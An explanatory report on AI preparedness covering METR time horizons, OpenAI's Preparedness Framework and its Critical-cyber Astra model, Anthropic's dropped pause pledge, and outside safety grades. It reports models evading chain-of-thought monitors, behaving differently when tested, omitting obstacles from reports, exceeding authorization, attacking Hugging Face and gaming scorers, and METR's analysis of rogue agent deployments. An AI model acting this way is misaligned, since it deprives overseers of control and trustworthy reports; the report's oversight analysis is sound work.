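# Whether governments and AI developers are prepared for rapid advances in AI capabilities

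## What being prepared for fast AI progress means

Preparedness for rapid progress in artificial intelligence is the ability of governments and AI companies to cope with new capabilities when they appear. It is a concern because AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, while laws, trained inspectorates and emergency plans take months or years to put together. The first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025, and its leaders issued an update before the end of the year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that one report a year could no longer capture the pace, and wondered whether the capacity to evaluate and govern AI would grow to match.

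Preparedness depends largely on a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the best model in the world for about a year. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models that have held the lead since then, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

### How fast AI has been improving

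The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to the model and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

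The number measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, but people often misread it as the time an AI system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A system with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

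Doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is d months, the horizon after t months is H × 2^(t/d). Small changes in d make a large difference over the time it takes to build an institution. In two years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every four.

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected a faster pace from 2024. METR (2026) listed GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in a table published in January. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. That is just over eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. Recent estimates of the doubling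 time cluster around four months.

Measurements near the top of this scale are uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that the newest models couldn't do. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's central estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

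On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks than before. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with task length doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but a working week roughly matches the earlier trend for a model from September 2026.

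People disagree about how much we can infer from such numbers about AI outside the test. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard for anyone who needs reliable work, and that all the tasks involve software. METR replies to the first objection that horizons at 80% success are shorter but have grown at much the same rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its human testers lack the background knowledge of someone who already knows the project.

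The evidence from workplaces is more damaging. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their own staff's requests to AI succeed. From those data, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the models can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest tasks more than 30 times as long. The OpenAI number includes Naam's own upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI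 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

So the models are much stronger at tasks where a computer can check the answer than at tasks where a person has to judge it. This offers only limited reassurance about preparedness, because a computer can check whether an attack has broken into a system. Naam's figures are more relevant to forecasts that AI will soon take over AI research, where choosing what to work on is a large part of the job.

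### Five requirements

In this report, being prepared means having five things before they are needed: information, legal authority, staff and tools, rehearsed plans, and the willingness to follow those plans. The order is this report's own, not an official standard, and follows the course of an emergency, from noticing that something has changed to sticking to the agreed response.

Being prepared requires someone to notice rapid progress in time to respond. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, so the estimate usually comes after the release. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. From May to November, its task suite could not reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. Outsiders who test only public models will also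 miss those that developers use internally before selling them. Bengio and colleagues also point to laboratory studies in which some models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently.

An official who sees a danger can do little about it without the authority to act. For a government, that means the legal power to demand a company's records, delay a release or have a running model switched off. Inside a company, it means a safety team can stop a launch that the sales side wants. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit, carried out a long investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with deep access to the company. Anthropic then had METR black out what Naam calls the most compelling evidence, and METR had no power to overrule that decision. A regulator might be able to overrule one like it, if its legislature had given it the power beforehand.

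Being prepared also requires staff and tools. One time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR's staff need at least one to two weeks to set up the model's access to tools, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and look for cases in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as having about 30 people, funding mainly from private philanthropies, and free computing credits from the large AI companies whose models it tests. A government that wants to run its own evaluations has to hire people with the same skills before it needs them.

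A rehearsed plan settles in advance who calls whom, who decides, and what happens if the first measure fails. Rehearsal matters because a plan can look complete on paper even though two ministries each assume the other will give the order. It also uncovers practical obstacles, such as an out-of-date contact list or night staff at a data centre who don't recognise the name of the agency calling them. Finding these faults in an exercise could prevent days of delay in a real emergency.

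The hardest requirement to check beforehand is that people follow the plan even when their rivals do not. In mid-November 2026, the best models of the three leading developers were within four points of one another on a widely used index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to scores in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by about two-thirds while a developer held back for three months. Executives know this when they sign a safety policy, and they will feel it more strongly when the policy requires them to wait. Governments have the same problem with other governments. A promise to stop is therefore weak evidence of preparedness until someone has kept it when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

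### Three kinds of fast progress

An institution may meet all five requirements for one kind of fast progress and fail them for another.

Fast progress is easiest to plan for when it is steady. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, a ministry can work out roughly what models will be able to do when a law takes effect or a new laboratory opens, and write its rules for those models instead of today's. The main difficulty is getting legislators to spend money and political effort on systems that don't exist yet. Regular reviews help, as do rules that an agency can amend without new legislation.

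Overall measures can hide a sudden jump in one ability. Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's software scale. Yet Marcus, citing a graph by Naam, notes that it was not far off the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An agency that watched only the index would have had little reason for alarm. Such gaps matter in hacking. Bengio and colleagues write that during 2025, leading models went from reproducing under 10% of a set of real software vulnerabilities on the first attempt to almost 30%. A test for the particular ability helps against such a jump, as does a quick way to warn the people who have to defend against it.

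Progress can also accelerate when AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, which shortens the doubling time. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, years of progress would take months or less. METR investigated this acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the difference. That explanation is open to challenge, since the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. If METR is right, any government schedule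 based on past doubling times will run late, and the earliest signs of acceleration will be inside a company.

A regulator that revises its rules every year could keep pace with steady progress but have no staff ready to respond when a new model turns out to be much better at hacking than the last one. A national cyber-defence team might respond well to that jump, but it would not see what was happening inside a developer's research department, where an acceleration would begin.

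### Readiness to adopt AI is a different thing

Several published rankings of "AI readiness" mostly measure whether a state can use AI, rather than whether it is prepared for rapid advances in AI capabilities. The most extensive, the Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in its 2025 edition. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) widened the question to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" On a smaller scale, the platform Apolitical (2026) uses answers to its AI Readiness Check, which 5,000 public servants from 26 countries completed in 2025, to describe how AI is developing in the public sector.

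The United States, for example, ranks first in the Oxford Insights index, which Iida and colleagues attribute to its private companies, research institutions and computing infrastructure. These help a country use AI, but they also mean that most frontier developers are American, so the US government has more to watch than any other. The US ranks higher for having these companies, but its rank is little evidence of whether officials would learn of a dangerous model before its release or could lawfully delay it. One of the index's six parts, Resilience, does include monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security, but a country can rank first overall without anyone having tested its emergency plan.

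## How the developers' safety thresholds held when models reached them

The companies that train frontier models have written their own plans for dangerous capabilities, usually called frontier safety frameworks, and in 2026 a new OpenAI model seriously tested one of them. The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will take these measures before we go further". The ability in the "if" half is called a capability threshold. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a promise, and a company can decide how to respond before it has a finished product and a launch date.

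METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published frameworks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of them set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for withholding a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the developers agreed to set thresholds, and California and the EU have since begun to require frameworks by law.

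### What OpenAI promised to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It addresses risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse. In cybersecurity, it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for exploitable flaws. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and it must have safeguards against misuse before release. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

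A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so the rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

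OpenAI tests its own models, and brings in outside testers if it thinks the case warrants it and can arrange it. For automated tests, it decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and experts can investigate further. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence, not only the scores. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members, and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

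OpenAI's framework was much more complete for High than for Critical. An appendix lists possible safeguards for a High model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, and checking their identities. The framework has no such list for Critical, as ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It also gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring to have testers attack its safeguards continuously. Such attacks can test the safeguards, but they give managers little practice in deciding to stop.

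### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI handled the first cyber threshold much as planned. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into systems to find hidden text. By November, a newer model scored 76%. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose that classification as a precaution, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI had published its list of safeguards almost ten months before the launch.

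GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer, was also a High model. In OpenAI's tests, it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. The framework requires extra safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to all of its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

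OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements and went ahead, while a significant number of tasks remained on hold. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28.

On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-defended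 browser when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test tempted the models to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

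OpenAI began the release on September 3. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports access for some cybersecurity customers that day and for most other paying customers later. The release came 27 days after OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement and two days after the formal declaration.

These events departed from the 2025 Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On August 18 OpenAI still said that it "will evolve" the framework, and it apparently published no new version before September 1, when it applied the old definitions to Astra. In May it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but in OpenAI (2026) it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

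Whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt is harder to judge. OpenAI could argue that it did, because it only suspected in August that the model was Critical, and had specified the safeguards by the time it was sure. On that reading, the halt lasted no time. The framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical, so a company can carry on while it "cannot rule out" that the model is, then announce the decision and the safeguards together once the safeguards are ready. Nothing in OpenAI's posts suggests that it delayed the declaration on purpose. But the rule is weak because it allows such a delay, and a time limit on the decision would strengthen it.

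The framework also sets no numerical standard for safeguards. OpenAI must judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it released Astra with a known weakness in its monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. That may well be true, but it means relying more on the model to behave well and less on monitoring to catch bad behaviour.

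### The reported end of the Preparedness team

During the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2023) had created the team along with the first version of the framework. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that the team ended in late July and that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

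OpenAI denied the Financial Times's report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on August 18, adding that the leaders for all three areas of the framework report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. OpenAI and the newspaper agree on where in the company the work is now done, but disagree about whether the arrangement still counts as a team.

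TNW argues, reasonably, that spreading the work out puts the people who assess a risk beside the engineers who can act on it. But it also puts them beside the people who want to ship the product, and it leaves no single group that sees all the risks. OpenAI also lost experienced leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, among several departures.

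The reorganisation did not necessarily change who makes the formal decision, since the framework gives that role to the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. The committee's role has become less clear. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the committee would review the reports on every release the framework covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the committee. This could be loose wording, but if OpenAI meant it literally, the review is now optional.

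### GPT-6.1 Astra held back, GPT-6.2 Astra released

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The decision was therefore based on the model's behavior and involved no new capability threshold. The framework lists following instructions as a possible safeguard against a harmful model but sets no minimum score for it.

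OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The next day, it said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

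The new model is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, which the framework defines as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework requires only security controls at that level. The next level, Critical, would again require a halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

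Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes mixed test results from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, even though poor reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the new models were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted what they refuse. Zvi thinks this solved part of the problem, but he doubts that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

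He also notes that there is no cyber threshold above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra is already at that level, so even a very large advance would not trigger any further measure. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity. Outside testers were less sure how far the models had advanced. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, no OpenAI model has reached Critical, but the company has started preparing for one that does by working through four scenarios of how it could do harm.

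### Did the thresholds work?

There is real evidence that the thresholds held. OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra within a day, before anyone outside the company could have known. In response to the finding, it began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, and it estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work itself. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the abilities that worried it most. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks if it did not take its framework seriously.

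However, it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the framework. In July, OpenAI models under test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI tightened its security afterwards. OpenAI describes its two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, as a response to that attack. Without the attack, a suspicion that Astra was Critical might have led to less restraint. The extra controls and partial pause that OpenAI dates to August 7 are better evidence of the framework's effect.

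The opposite view is that the thresholds gave way once they became expensive to follow. In 2025 OpenAI's rule was to halt development of a Critical model. In 2026 it slowed some of the work, continued the rest, and sold the model two days after declaring it Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. On this view, the framework binds OpenAI only weakly because the company can revise its commitments just as they come into force.

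The Astra case suggests that the threshold worked well as a warning and as a way to get money and computing power for safety. OpenAI never promised to keep a Critical model off the market for good, and its framework is meant to provide safeguards that let people use a dangerous model safely. But the case is poor evidence that the threshold would stop a release. OpenAI concluded within four weeks that its safeguards were sufficient, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

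The thresholds would face a harder test if a model's safeguards took a year to build while competitors released their own models. The closest case so far is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and had a replacement ready in less than two months.

### Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause

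Anthropic changed its promise before a model could test it in this way. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

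The argument for the change is that one company's pause may achieve little. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues cite, Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the less careful companies will build the most advanced models. A promise that a company intends to keep is arguably also better than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure.

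The new condition removes the pause when it would be hardest to keep. With the three leading developers as close together as they were in November 2026, the condition for a pause may rarely be met.

OpenAI also has a competition clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's condition because it takes effect only after a rival has released such a model. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts on Astra.

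### Why the companies' thresholds do not match

Anterola and colleagues show why it is mostly impossible for an outsider to work out how each company would have classified Astra. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described dangerous hacking abilities but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 removed the category, so although Anthropic still tests for these abilities, it has not committed to any response. Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold roughly comparable to OpenAI's High, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical.

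Even the two comparable thresholds measure different things. OpenAI assesses what a model can do, while Google DeepMind assesses how much additional harm to expect from it, so the same model could be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Each company also relies largely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The definitions also keep changing. In an April 2026 update to its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a new type of threshold, called a tracked capability level, for some kinds of risk.

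Anterola and colleagues propose translating the thresholds for misuse into one unit, expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the damage that a successful attack does:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They do this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it, and the difference is the harm the model adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The last step adjusts for who can use the model. If limiting it to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth of what open access would cause, $25 million remains. OpenAI's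 classification leaves out this last step, which is why Astra is Critical no matter how few people can use its hacking abilities.

The method is hard to apply because its inputs are uncertain. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's count of reported losses for 2024 was only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for the success rates and the effects of restricted access. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

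The researchers do better with AI that speeds up AI research, where they measure the speed of progress directly. An assessor would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its past trend, and check whether a new model departs from that trend. The researchers think such a threshold would fit the language all three companies use.

Setting a common minimum would also require deciding how much harm is too much. The laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at a dollar amount hundreds of times higher. Anterola and colleagues argue that outsiders could begin comparing and auditing the companies now, but enforcement would require an oversight body that could inspect them and impose consequences.

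## How outside assessors grade the developers

Outsiders check the developers' safety judgments in two main ways. Some grade what the companies disclose, and others negotiate access to unreleased models and internal records.

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gave them research papers, policy documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers. The final grades are averages of the experts' US-style letter grades, which run from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3).

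### The grades of July 2026

Nobody did better than a C+, and three companies failed.

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Yes |
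| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. On this scale a C+ is worth 2.3 points, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The gap between the top three developers and the rest is much larger and probably more reliable.

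Anthropic scored highest in five of the six domains and got its best grade, a B+, for information sharing. OpenAI scored highest in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. Every company's grade for existential safety was its lowest or tied for its lowest.

### Why existential safety scores lowest

Existential safety is the domain most relevant to preparedness because it covers work to keep increasingly capable AI systems under human control. In the 2025 editions, its four indicators were a company's strategy for controlling systems smarter than people, its monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, its own technical safety research, and its support for outside safety research. The 2026 edition also has four indicators. The institute's summary lists the highest grade as C-, but the highest grade in its table is D+.

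The reviewers gave the companies some credit. Anthropic had built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, Google DeepMind had committed to monitoring, Meta had added provisions on loss of control to its policy, and OpenAI had called for new governing institutions. The reviewers still judged such efforts "entirely inadequate". They were also sceptical of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and of reading a model's chain of thought, because "detection is not prevention". Detection alone does not prevent harm, but it can help a company do so if someone is ready to stop the model when a problem is detected.

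The standard is also very high. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 2026 reviewers, who wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. Russell says the companies admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. Nobody knows how to prove that the risk from a frontier model is anywhere near as low as he wants. A company may therefore get an F because it has neglected the problem or because it has worked on it without solving it. The company is unprepared either way, but it is hard to tell from six Fs in a row which companies are trying.

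### How the grades have changed

The index's first edition, in December 2024, graded six companies on 42 indicators and ranked Anthropic first with a C, while OpenAI got a D+. The summer 2025 edition graded seven companies on 33 indicators and raised Anthropic to a C+ and OpenAI to a C. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each. The index added Mistral in 2026.

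Because the companies and indicators changed between editions, a one-grade change is weak evidence that a company's behaviour changed. The pattern over several editions is more informative. Anthropic has had the same grade for three editions, and in December 2025 the reviewers found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling smarter-than-human systems. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew at least sevenfold. The grades are crude, but they don't show safety practice improving at anything like that rate.

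Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause.

### How far to trust the index

The reviewers work mostly from public documents, so a company that writes a lot about safety has an advantage over one that does the same work quietly. The survey is supposed to make up for this, but the four companies at the bottom of the ranking did not respond. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* identified them as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They may have lost points by not answering, or companies with little to report may not bother to answer, and the scores don't show which. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was having an effect inside the companies and that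 the number taking part showed that "they care". But five companies had also answered in December 2025, when only eight were graded.

The answers are the companies' own statements. In the survey responses that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published that summer, for example, OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early versions of its o3 model. A reviewer could confirm some of that from METR's published report on o3. It is much harder to confirm an answer about how a company monitors its staff's use of an unreleased model.

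Besides grading developers, the institute has campaigned for AI regulation and a prohibition on superintelligence. When the July edition came out, Tegmark said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", and several of the reviewers share his concerns. A strict panel would lower every company's grades without necessarily changing their order, so the ranking is more reliable than the Fs. The ranking could still be biased if the panel favors companies that talk about the dangers its members worry about.

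Mistral made a similar objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral's customers add the safety controls they need. Outsiders can also examine the models, which Mistral considers a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The argument has some merit for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model. It does less to explain Mistral's D- for information sharing, because a company can publish its safety tests whether or not it publishes the model.

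The largest gap in the institute's summary is the lack of evidence that companies with better grades have fewer incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that a strong governance score does not show how a model will behave in use, and notes that the reviewers considered nothing after June 3. OpenAI had just come first in risk assessment when its models attacked Hugging Face in July. One incident doesn't make the grades worthless, since a company that runs more tests gives its models more chances to misbehave in them. A fair check would compare grades with incidents over several editions and adjust for how much each company tests and discloses.

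### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, got approval for the private information it wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report on all four.

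METR asked whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing or agreeing. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected making one that robust to get substantially easier for them within months.

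This is more useful for preparedness than a letter grade, because a security team can act on it. METR also had more independence than in earlier work, when some companies could review and approve its reports. This time, companies couldn't veto the publication as a whole. But METR let any company leave the project silently before approving the use of its information, and it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. Because it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, readers learn that the industry has a problem but not which company's is worst.

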